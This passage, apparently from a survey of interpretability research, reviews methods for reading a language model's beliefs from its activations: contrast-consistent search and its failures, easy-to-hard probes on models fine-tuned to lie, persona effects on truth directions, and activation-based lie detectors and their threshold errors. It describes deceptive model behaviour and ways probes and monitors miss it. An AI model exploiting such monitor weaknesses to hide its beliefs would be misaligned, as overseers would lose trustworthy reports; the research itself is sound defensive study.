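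The theorems show only that such probes exist among all possible functions. CCS uses a linear probe, which can follow word counts only if the model's activations contain a suitable direction, and training would still have to find that direction. In practice, the probe CCS finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations, which has to be determined by experiment.

So Farquhar and colleagues planted a feature in prompts that asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about the sentiment of film reviews. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of CCS, PCA and K-means at judging sentiment fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. PCA and K-means, applied to the same pairs as CCS, sorted the prompts by the inserted word instead. When the researchers trained CCS from 50 random starting points, a substantial number of the resulting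 probes also separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

Another experiment used a distraction more common in real data, someone's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her verdict on each review, chosen at random as positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her verdict emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the direction these methods found may not represent Alice's belief, since it could just track whether her word matches the answer word.

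A third experiment avoids that ambiguity by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. In the prompt's examples, she classified texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they performed well on other topics. PCA and K-means mostly remained accurate. This result is the most worrying of the three for CCS, because the model had to infer the false answer from information about a character, much as a human simulator would.

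Logistic regression trained with labels did well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers and the unsupervised methods had selected something else. In the companion post *Discussion*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues estimated a more than 95 percent chance that CCS would not directly help to implement alignment strategies, and a 70 percent chance that the same was true of consistency-based unsupervised methods in general.

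### Replies and repairs

Burns had set out the case for going without labels in a 2022 companion post on how the original paper fits into a wider plan for aligning AI. He mainly argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones, because a method that never relied on human judgement has no obvious reason to fail when people can no longer judge the answer. Burns accepted that some features besides the model's knowledge would pass the consistency test, but expected them to be few enough for people to list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own.

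One response is a stricter consistency test. The research group EleutherAI developed a method called VINC-S, which also requires a statement to get roughly the same score as its paraphrases. This should exclude scores that depend on accidents of wording, but not obviously those that track Alice's opinion of a film, because her opinion also stays the same when someone rephrases the question.

Another approach is to improve the normalisation. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the members of a pair, the answer word, and implicitly relies on truth being the next most prominent. They instead sort the activations into clusters and normalise within each one. If the "Banana" prompts form one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, subtracting each cluster's average removes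 what its prompts have in common. This works only if the unwanted feature is prominent enough to form clusters and truth does not form them too.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) offers a more recent partial defence. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each half of the loss alone, on five datasets where CCS works well with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Accuracy was 81 to 100 percent with the confidence term alone, but only 60 to 70 percent with the consistency term alone. They argue that the consistency term does worse because scores can add up to nearly zero along any direction where the activations hardly vary. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions of high variance, where consistency is informative, but it does so even when the feature of interest isn't prominent.

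They therefore ask for consistency relative to variance. One version of their method finds the direction

$$v = \arg\min_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \big(v \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^+)\big)\big(v \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\big)$$

The sum is very negative when the two members of each pair have large scores of opposite sign. Finding the direction that minimizes the sum is an eigenvalue problem, so it has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random start. Solving it also gives further directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures its contrast. If one eigenvalue stands out, the pairs isolate a single feature. CCS was unreliable on the datasets where no eigenvalue stood out.

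On COPA, a set of questions about likely causes and effects, CCS was right only 59 percent of the time on average. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples with the most extreme scores on the top direction and found that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction picked the correct answer 70 percent of the time. On this view, CCS often fails because the pairs differ in more than truth, and researchers can diagnose that. But people had to understand the answers to recognise the pleasantness direction. A large eigenvalue that stands out from the rest also shows only that one feature dominates, and that feature could be a character's opinion rather than truth.

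Burns later joined a project that drops the search for a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for a whole set of labels that the model finds coherent. For labels $y_i$ on inputs $x_i$, it tries to maximise

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples})$$

together with a score for simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to one sum cannot both be correct. The model then trains on the labels it has produced. With Llama 3 models, this matched training on the datasets' own labels for checking mathematics, spotting misconceptions and judging helpfulness. Unlike CCS, it also worked at the scale of a commercial assistant.

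ICM assumes that the concept people want is already the natural way for the model to sort the examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the ICM paper, includes a task designed to break this assumption, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than guessing on it. Truth is much less arbitrary than that rule, but a widely held misconception could also produce a coherent set of labels.

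### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalization uses labels, but only reliable ones from questions people can check. It assumes that a model represents truth in the same way for questions people can't check, and that training on the easy questions finds truth rather than something else that coincides with it on those questions. To test the method, we need a model that gives false answers to hard questions although it has the information to answer correctly, and we need to know the right answers ourselves.

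Mallen and colleagues built such models in 2023 by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Their "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic error when it contains Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Given "37 + 15 = 62", the model should output "True" for Bob and "False" for Alice. They fine-tuned eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

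In the main test, they fitted probes to the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, where people could in principle verify both the answer and the model's honesty. They then applied the probes to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. The training data fits "this is correct" and "this is what the model will say" equally well because the two coincide for Alice, but they can differ for Bob.

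Their measure starts from AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. They then place each probe between a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling of 0.87 comes from probes fitted to the correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor of 0.53 from probes fitted to Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, which recovers about 75 percent of the gap. It recovered 89 percent of the gap when the questions did not also become harder. The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions.

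| Method | Fitted to Alice's easy questions | Fitted to all questions, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75 | – |
| Difference of means | 69 | – |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54 | 36 |
| CCS | 54 | 15 |

CCS is attractive because it can train on questions nobody can label, but training on them made it much worse. In its favour, Mallen and colleagues found that CCS, like PCA, rarely switched to following Bob, so a probe that did well on the easy questions usually did well on Bob's too. Supervised probes were less predictable. They tended to follow the truth in the middle layers but sometimes followed the model's upcoming output in later ones, so the layer had to be chosen carefully. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, which required only trusted data.

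They also tried to detect Bob's influence without recovering the right answer. For each question, they collected the probe's scores at every layer into a vector $x$ and computed its distance from the scores on Alice's easy questions, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

The distance is large when the scores form an unusual pattern across the layers. With the best probes, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, although the detector had seen no examples of Bob. People can use the distance to decide when to distrust an answer, but they would have to choose a threshold, and a detector fitted only to easy questions might also flag honest answers to hard ones.

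These results are encouraging for the purpose closest to the SmartVault problem, but the set-up favoured the probes in some ways. The base models had mostly learned the correct answers before Mallen and colleagues added the errors, and the fine-tuning changed the weights as little as possible. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe's share fell from 76 to 69 percent on the models they compared. A model that had learned to give false answers throughout its training might not represent the truth in a form that probes can read as easily.

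"Hard" also meant a harder instance of the same task, such as adding larger numbers or locating a less populous city. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) instead increased the number of steps needed to check a statement. Its statements range from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many cities in a list are in Germany, and from one arithmetic operation to three. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, probes could separate true from false statements of simple facts in the early to middle layers, but could do so for counting and arithmetic only in much later layers. Probes fitted to simple facts lost much of their accuracy on statements that took a few more steps to check. This is a problem for the easy-to-hard approach because the questions people can't check will often be the ones that take many steps.

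### Both approaches under less convenient conditions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on data they deliberately made awkward, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are newer than the models in the original experiments but much less capable than the best models of 2026. The unsupervised methods included CCS, PCA and a method related to ICM that needs less compute. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, which served as the easy questions.

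Canavan and colleagues first repeated the Alice experiment on school mathematics, with a character agreeing with one of two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' view that the methods pick up the more prominent feature. Canavan and colleagues then tested political claims from a fact-checking website, without adding a distracting feature. They asked whether each claim was correct, and nearly every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, gave answers that matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only combinations of many PCA directions were the exception, and these failed to avoid the more prominent feature on another dataset.

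Unbalanced data caused a different problem. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless examples, and CCS's normalisation could then remove the difference it is meant to preserve. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which was not trained on those examples, reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. On the mathematics problems, however, CCS did badly when every training solution was correct but surprisingly well when every one was wrong.

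Some questions have no answer that the model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics with statements of political values, which a good method should score near the middle. All the methods were about as confident on the values as on the mathematics, or more so. Their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the method related to ICM marked all the politically liberal statements as correct, which suggests that a set of labels can be thoroughly coherent and still describe a point of view.

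One possible remedy is to combine the approaches, using CCS to find prominent features in the hard questions and labelled easy questions to rule out features other than truth. Canavan and colleagues tried this by adding the two losses. This sometimes helped, but neither it nor averaging over many probes was reliable. They could detect these failures only because they had kept the correct answers for testing. Someone using the same methods on questions that nobody can answer would get confident scores whether or not the probe had found truth.

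## Testing whether a direction tracks what the model believes

A probe can give right answers without detecting what the model believes. It might instead detect how a sentence is worded, how familiar a claim is, or what a particular speaker would say, any of which can coincide with truth on the statements researchers usually test. To tell these possibilities apart, we need an account of what a belief would be in a language model, and experiments that a direction would fail if it tracked something other than belief.

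### What would count as a belief

Some critics deny that a language model has beliefs for a direction to track. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is optimized for with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth about many things. A model trained to predict text might also represent which statements are true, if that improves its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein treat whether models do this as an open empirical question.

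We can often infer people's beliefs from their choices. When someone chooses between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, the choice shows which they think is more likely. A language model can't spend the dollar, so the offer may give it no incentive to pick the likelier option. Asking the model directly is also a problem, because its answer can depend on anything in the prompt, including hints about what kind of answer fits. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a post on earlier work by the same two philosophers, concludes that no prompt can get outside the "language game" the model is playing. But researchers can read every activation, change it and rerun the model from the same state, which nobody can do with a person.

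Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a level of confidence, and that the model uses along with other information to work out its output. They propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the probe's scores are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. If beliefs are to explain why a model performs well, most of them should be true. Someone interpreting an unknown language makes a similar assumption about its speakers, and starts with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. But the test questions need settled answers, and on settled questions truth coincides with properties such as "most Westerners believe this" or "this is true and easy to verify online". We therefore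 can't infer from accuracy on these questions that the probe would be right about unsettled ones, such as whether string theory is true.

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that no probe can capture truth completely. The argument relies on self-reference, as in "this sentence has no proof". The argument matters less for belief than for truth, since a model can be wrong or undecided about such a sentence and still have beliefs about ordinary facts, like where Paris is.

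Coherence means that the scores respect the logical relations between statements. If "Paris is in France" scores high, its negation should score low, a paraphrase should score about the same, and the method should also work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If the scores don't fit together in this way, there is no single answer to what the model believes. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model should not believe both that it does and that it doesn't. Coherence is too weak a test on its own, as Farquhar and colleagues showed for features found without labels, because a fictional character's opinions can be coherent too.

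Uniformity requires the same way of reading the activations to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth with a separate mechanism for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe fitted to cities would then reveal none of its beliefs about other subjects. Eliciting latent knowledge is hard without uniformity, because the probe has to work on questions for which nobody has the labels to fit a new probe.

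Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. But beliefs don't determine behaviour by themselves. A deceptive model relies on what it actually believes as much as an honest one does, but gives different answers. A good test of use therefore needs a task where we know in advance how a change of belief should change the output.

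### Correlation, manipulation, termination and recovery

Zou and colleagues sort the experiments on a direction into four types. Correlation experiments check whether scores predict the concept, on familiar and unfamiliar data. The other three are the causal tests described earlier: manipulation (strengthening or suppressing the activity), termination (removing it) and recovery (restoring it). Correlation experiments mainly show how accurate the scores are, while the causal tests mainly show whether the model uses the direction.

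To remove a direction $v$ from an activation $h$, researchers subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

In the earlier example, $h = (2, 5, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The score is 2.0, so we subtract $2.0v = (1.2, 0, 1.6)$ and get $(0.8, 5, -0.6)$, which scores $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Once we do this to every activation at that layer, they all score zero along $v$, and later layers can recover the concept only if other directions also carry information about it.

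Zou and colleagues ran three of the four tests in their comparison of extraction methods on a concept they call utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a scenario is. In the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and let the model write 40 more tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier judged whether adding the direction produced the more positive continuation.

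In the comparison of extraction methods, logistic regression classified best but hardly changed what the model wrote. The direction found by a method called Prompt Difference classified and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. A researcher who ran only the correlation test would have chosen logistic regression, and one who stopped after the manipulation test might have concluded that the model needed the Prompt Difference direction.

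Each of these results is hard to interpret alone. If removal has no effect, the model may not use the direction, or it may hold the same information elsewhere. A failure to steer is also inconclusive, because the best layer for reading may not be the best one for steering. The manipulation test measured the tone of the text, so a vector that made the model write more cheerfully would pass even if it didn't change how pleasant the model judged the scenario to be.

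### Negated sentences

Early truth probes failed a basic test of coherence because they did not handle negation reliably. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes failed even after training on some other negated sentences. Contrast-Consistent Search was not robust to negation either.

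Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024. They suggested that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. We can write the idea as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ separates true statements from false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated. The polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ also separates them, but with the sign reversed for negated statements. The table gives an example with $\mu = 0$, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$.

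| Statement | Activation | Score, probe fitted to affirmative statements | Score, probe fitted to both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A difference of means over the two affirmative statements gives a direction proportional to $(1, 2)$, which separates them but ranks the negated ones in the wrong order. With all four statements, the polarity-dependent part cancels and leaves $(1, 0)$, which classifies all four correctly. The activation's second entry is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, with or without a "not", so the first probe in this example mostly measures whether two names belong together.

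More generally, the probe fitted to affirmative statements has direction $t_G + t_P$, and on negated statements the gap between its true and false scores is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

The probe fails whenever the polarity-dependent part is the larger one. Poulis and colleagues found a pattern like this in a layer-by-layer analysis of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. From layer 4 on, a probe fitted to affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on other such statements. On negated statements, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant, and the probe worked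 on negated statements as well.

Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where each direction explained about a third of that variance. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing, not a lasting property of how it represents truth. This is fairly good news for truth probes, because the negation failure has a known cause and can be remedied by fitting the probe to both affirmative and negated sentences and by not reading from too early a layer. The failure also shows that a probe can be nearly perfect on new statements of the same form and still be reading something other than truth.

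### Wording and plausibility

The most cited evidence for a truth direction comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They built simple datasets of true and false statements about the locations of cities, comparisons of numbers and translations from Spanish, and reported that a linear probe fitted to one dataset often worked on another. In Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes transferred better as the models got larger. They could also make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing its activations along the direction while it judged them. This is direct evidence that the model uses the direction, at least when judging simple facts.

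The probes might have been picking up wording. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on short sequences of characters and words from the text, with no access to the model. A probe has to be more accurate than these classifiers before its score shows anything about the model. Within a single dataset, the classifiers were mostly near chance, but on comparisons of numbers their accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99. The wording of the numbers is enough to predict the answer in those comparisons, presumably because a statement that begins with a very large number and continues "is larger than" is usually true. A probe that does well when fitted and tested on them therefore shows little about the model.

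The probes' transfer between datasets held up in the test. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49 on translations, which is chance level, while the published probes scored 0.97. Garg calculates that the probes' score is 94 percent of the way from the classifier's score to perfect accuracy. This measure is similar to the share recovered in the experiments on quirky models.

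When the probes were trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the floor was 0.50 and the probes reached 0.96 to 0.99. For comparison, Garg applied the same method to published probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and income from a conversation. Those probes reached 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only the text reached 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes added almost nothing.

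This rules out the simplest explanation based on wording. It doesn't rule out that the probe tracks plausibility, meaning how likely people are to say such a thing, because you can't judge plausibility from the letters of a sentence. The negated translations are some evidence against the plausibility explanation. People rarely write down what a Spanish word does not mean, so a probe that tracked only how often people make a claim should have struggled to tell true negations from false ones.

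A recent experiment on historical beliefs points the other way. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data, scaling the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then scored false claims that people once accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model fine-tuned to play historical characters, these claims averaged 0.43. Fine-tuning had raised the average by only 0.05, from roughly 0.38, so the probe apparently scores old errors considerably higher than ordinary falsehoods even without it. The model may be less sure that they are false, or the probe may respond partly to how often people have asserted them. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes may track how likely a statement is to appear, rather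 than belief.

### One truth direction or several

Statements about cities, numbers and translations cover different subjects, but the model can evaluate most of them in one step. Even within this range, Marks and Tegmark found cases where the direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements. One hypothesis they considered was that models linearly represent the truth of several types of statement but have no unified truth feature.

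The gap is wider between recalling a fact and computing an answer. As the easy-to-hard results showed, probes fitted to simple facts lose accuracy on statements that take several steps to check. Results from Poulis and colleagues suggest why. The model can judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" by checking two facts, without counting, and truth became readable at about as early a layer as it did for simple facts. With five cities, that shortcut is unavailable, and truth became readable at a much later layer. So the depth at which truth becomes readable depends on how the model has to judge the statement. The directions found at different late layers were also similar to one another for simple facts but less so for arithmetic and longer counts, which makes it harder to speak of a single direction even within one task.

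Herrmann and Levinstein would not count this as a complete failure of uniformity. To judge "A and B", a model plausibly has to judge each part first, so the result should appear in a later layer. A rule for which layer to read for each type of statement would be uniform in their sense if people could apply it without knowing the answer. No such rule exists yet for the long, many-step questions that matter most for latent knowledge. Another option is to train probes on more varied data. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes fitted to a single task failed to generalize but improved when trained on more than 40 datasets.

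The direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues told the model to assess whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting the statement, the direction changed considerably and probes could transfer better to statements of fact. They also cite work in which adding a premise before a statement could shift the statement's score. We would expect some sensitivity to context, because a model with beliefs should update them when given evidence. But a model can also accept a premise for the sake of a story, and then the score may reflect what is true in the text instead of what the model believes.

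### Beliefs that training has changed

Most of these tests use statements that models get right, where belief and truth coincide. A stronger test changes what the model believes and checks whether the reading changes to match. Models trained to lie may be unsuitable for this test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that many of them do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

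In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents. They made four sets of news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other texts about how people use AI assistants. The sets were matched except for the motive they attributed to most users: helping others, exploiting others, legitimately advancing themselves, or just finishing the task. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on each set.

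Kumar and colleagues derived the truth direction from the original model, using unrelated statements about cities and Spanish words in affirmative and negated form. When they applied it unchanged to the four copies, it scored the claims each copy had trained on higher than the competing claims. The pattern held when they negated the claims. It also matched what the models said and partly matched what they did. In a game where a player sends money to a stranger and hopes to get some back, models trained to see users as exploitative expected a smaller return than those trained to see them as helpful.

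This is some of the best evidence that a truth direction can follow a model's beliefs. The four accounts can't all be right about what most users want, so the direction was not simply tracking which claims were true. It may have tracked familiarity instead of belief, because each copy had trained on more than 12,000 documents that supported its own account. The scores and the behaviour changed together, but that doesn't establish that the models used the direction when they decided how much to send.

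### When the model plays a role

Role-play separates what a model says from what it presumably believes. An actor playing a medieval astronomer says the Sun goes round the Earth without believing it. The distinction is less clear for a language model, because on one influential view it produces all its text by inferring what sort of speaker it should be and continuing in character. If so, a probe might read features of that speaker. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) extracted directions that separate characters such as a "coverup operator" from characters such as a "whistleblower". In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, deception probes limited to these directions transferred better between most datasets than probes on the full activations.

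Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a truth probe's readings change with the character. Their 15 characters were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of a period. For each character, they wrote 120 statements that the character would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. All 240 are false today, so a direction that tracks only present-day truth should treat the two groups alike.

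They induced the characters most simply with a system prompt describing the character, after which the model answered every question about its identity in character. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the character's voice, and tried a more intensive procedure called Open Character Training, which trains the model on a written account of the character's worldview and then on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the probe scale, 0 is again the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

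| Training | Rise in the probe score of false claims | Model defends the claim when challenged | Model reasons from the claim elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its score is for different statements, ones that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what the model says but leaves its representation of truth mostly intact. Prompting also had little effect on that representation. On this interpretation, the probe works as intended, since it keeps tracking the model's own view while the model speaks as someone else.

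The probe did respond to the character, however. It marked down falsehoods less when the character would have believed them than when the character would have rejected them. This held for all 15 characters under prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, and for 14 under Open Character Training. The model from Open Character Training defended its false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did, yet its probe score rose less than half as much. If defending a claim and reasoning from it are signs of belief, the probe missed much of the change in belief.

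Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether a model's answers depend on the truth direction. When models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, they called 41 to 89 percent of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 percent normally. The truth probe's readings shifted the same way. Removing the truth directions from the activations shrank the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 percent. The effect should have largely disappeared if the persona worked by changing what the model represents as true and the answer followed from that. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods called true by 60 percentage points, a rise of at least 52 points would have remained after the removal.

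A second probe, at the position where the model produces its answer, looked much more promising because its scores had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer, but it accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the effect. Correlation alone would have wrongly suggested that this probe had found the basis of the answer. The results were similar when models answered in full sentences and when fine-tuning induced the persona. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. Ghosh also tested only linear probes, so the model may carry the same information in a form they don't capture.

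The two studies seem to disagree about whether readings follow the character, partly because they measure the effect differently. Sturgeon and colleagues emphasize that the readings for false claims moved only a little towards the level of true ones. But they also found a consistent difference between claims the character would have believed and claims it would not, which fits Ghosh's result. In both studies, the change in the readings is much too small to account for the change in the answers.

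If a direction represents the model's own beliefs, its readings should stay the same during role-play, and in-character answers should not depend on it. If it represents the character's beliefs, the readings should change and the answers should depend on it. Ghosh's results fit neither account well, because the readings changed but the answers barely depended on the directions. The directions might instead register which claims suit the current context, as a by-product that the model hardly uses in answering. Removing the same directions while the model answers as itself would help test this. If its answers then became much less accurate, as Marks and Tegmark's intervention suggests they might, the directions would matter for the model's own judgements, and the model would not rely on them in role-play.

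Either possibility is a problem for monitoring. An AI assistant is also playing a character of sorts, and if the direction's reading shifts with that character, even slightly, the model could appear to believe a falsehood it is telling.

### Judging a claim to have found a model's beliefs

A reader who meets such a claim can ask the following questions.

- Does the probe beat a classifier that has only the text, on a dataset it was not fitted to?
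- Do its scores reverse when someone negates a statement, and stay about the same when someone rephrases it?
- Does it work on statements that take several steps to check, at a layer the researchers chose without looking at the test answers?
- Did the researchers include true claims that few people believe and false ones that many do?
- When training changes what the model believes, do the scores follow, and do they hold still when the model only plays a part?
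- How much do the model's answers change when researchers remove the direction, compared with removing a random one?

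## Detecting lies from activations

A reading vector scores one activation at a time, but a response of 100 tokens read at 20 layers has 2,000 activations. To build a lie detector, researchers have to choose how to combine these scores into one number and how high that number must be for the detector to flag the response. Both choices can change the results a good deal even if the vector stays the same.

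### From scores to alarms

Zou and colleagues built an early detector from their honesty vector. For each token $t$, they took the honesty scores at the middle 20 layers, where reading worked best, reversed their sign and added them up:

$$d_t = -\sum_{\ell} v_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,t}$$

Here $v_\ell$ is the honesty vector for layer $\ell$, and $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at that layer. A high $d_t$ means the activations resemble those of a model told to be dishonest.

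In one demonstration, the model plays a student who got a D- and secretly threw out the teacher's gradebook. The teacher asks the students to report their own grades. The model first said it would admit to the D-. When the user asked what it would say if it had to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the detector's scores rose. At the point where its honest answer named the grade, the model had given D a probability of 39.8 percent and C 37.3 percent, so it had come close to claiming a better grade. Zou and colleagues concluded that a model can lean towards lying without this showing in its final text.

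The detector also fired when the model only discussed lying. The honest answer included the remark that it might be tempting to "say that I did better" but that honesty was important, and those words raised the score. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign that the vector corresponds to dishonest thought processes, though they acknowledged that it complicates lie detection. Such a monitor would flag a model explaining why fraud is wrong. The detector also responded to hallucinations, falsehoods that a model makes up without any apparent motive. Zou and colleagues showed examples but no error rates.

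To measure error rates, we need a threshold. A common method is to average the token scores over each response in a large set of ordinary honest responses, then set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages, so that about 1 percent of the responses score above it. This method needs no examples of lies, but the 1 percent false positive rate holds only for honest text that resembles the responses used to set the threshold.

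### Error rates when lies are rare

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector of this kind caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest responses. As Cooney and colleagues describe it, the training data pairs simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive. Each statement stops five words early, and a classifier learns from the activations for the last five remaining tokens. Stopping early presumably keeps the text from giving away whether the statement will be true.

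Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute could reproduce this figure only by following the released code where it appears to differ from the published method. The method sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the response averages, but the code used the 99th percentile of all the individual token scores pooled together. When they set the threshold as the method describes, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

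The corrected threshold catches fewer lies, so it must be higher, and the original one was probably flagging more than 1 percent of honest responses. Differences in response length can cause this. Suppose that 97 of 100 honest responses have 100 tokens that all score 0.1, and the other three have five tokens that all score 0.5. Only 15 of the 9,715 tokens score 0.5, so the 99th percentile of token scores is 0.1. A threshold just above 0.1 flags the three short responses, which are 3 percent of the honest ones, and catches a lie that averages 0.3. The 99th percentile of the response averages is 0.5, and a threshold set there misses the lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, had a large effect on the detection rate.

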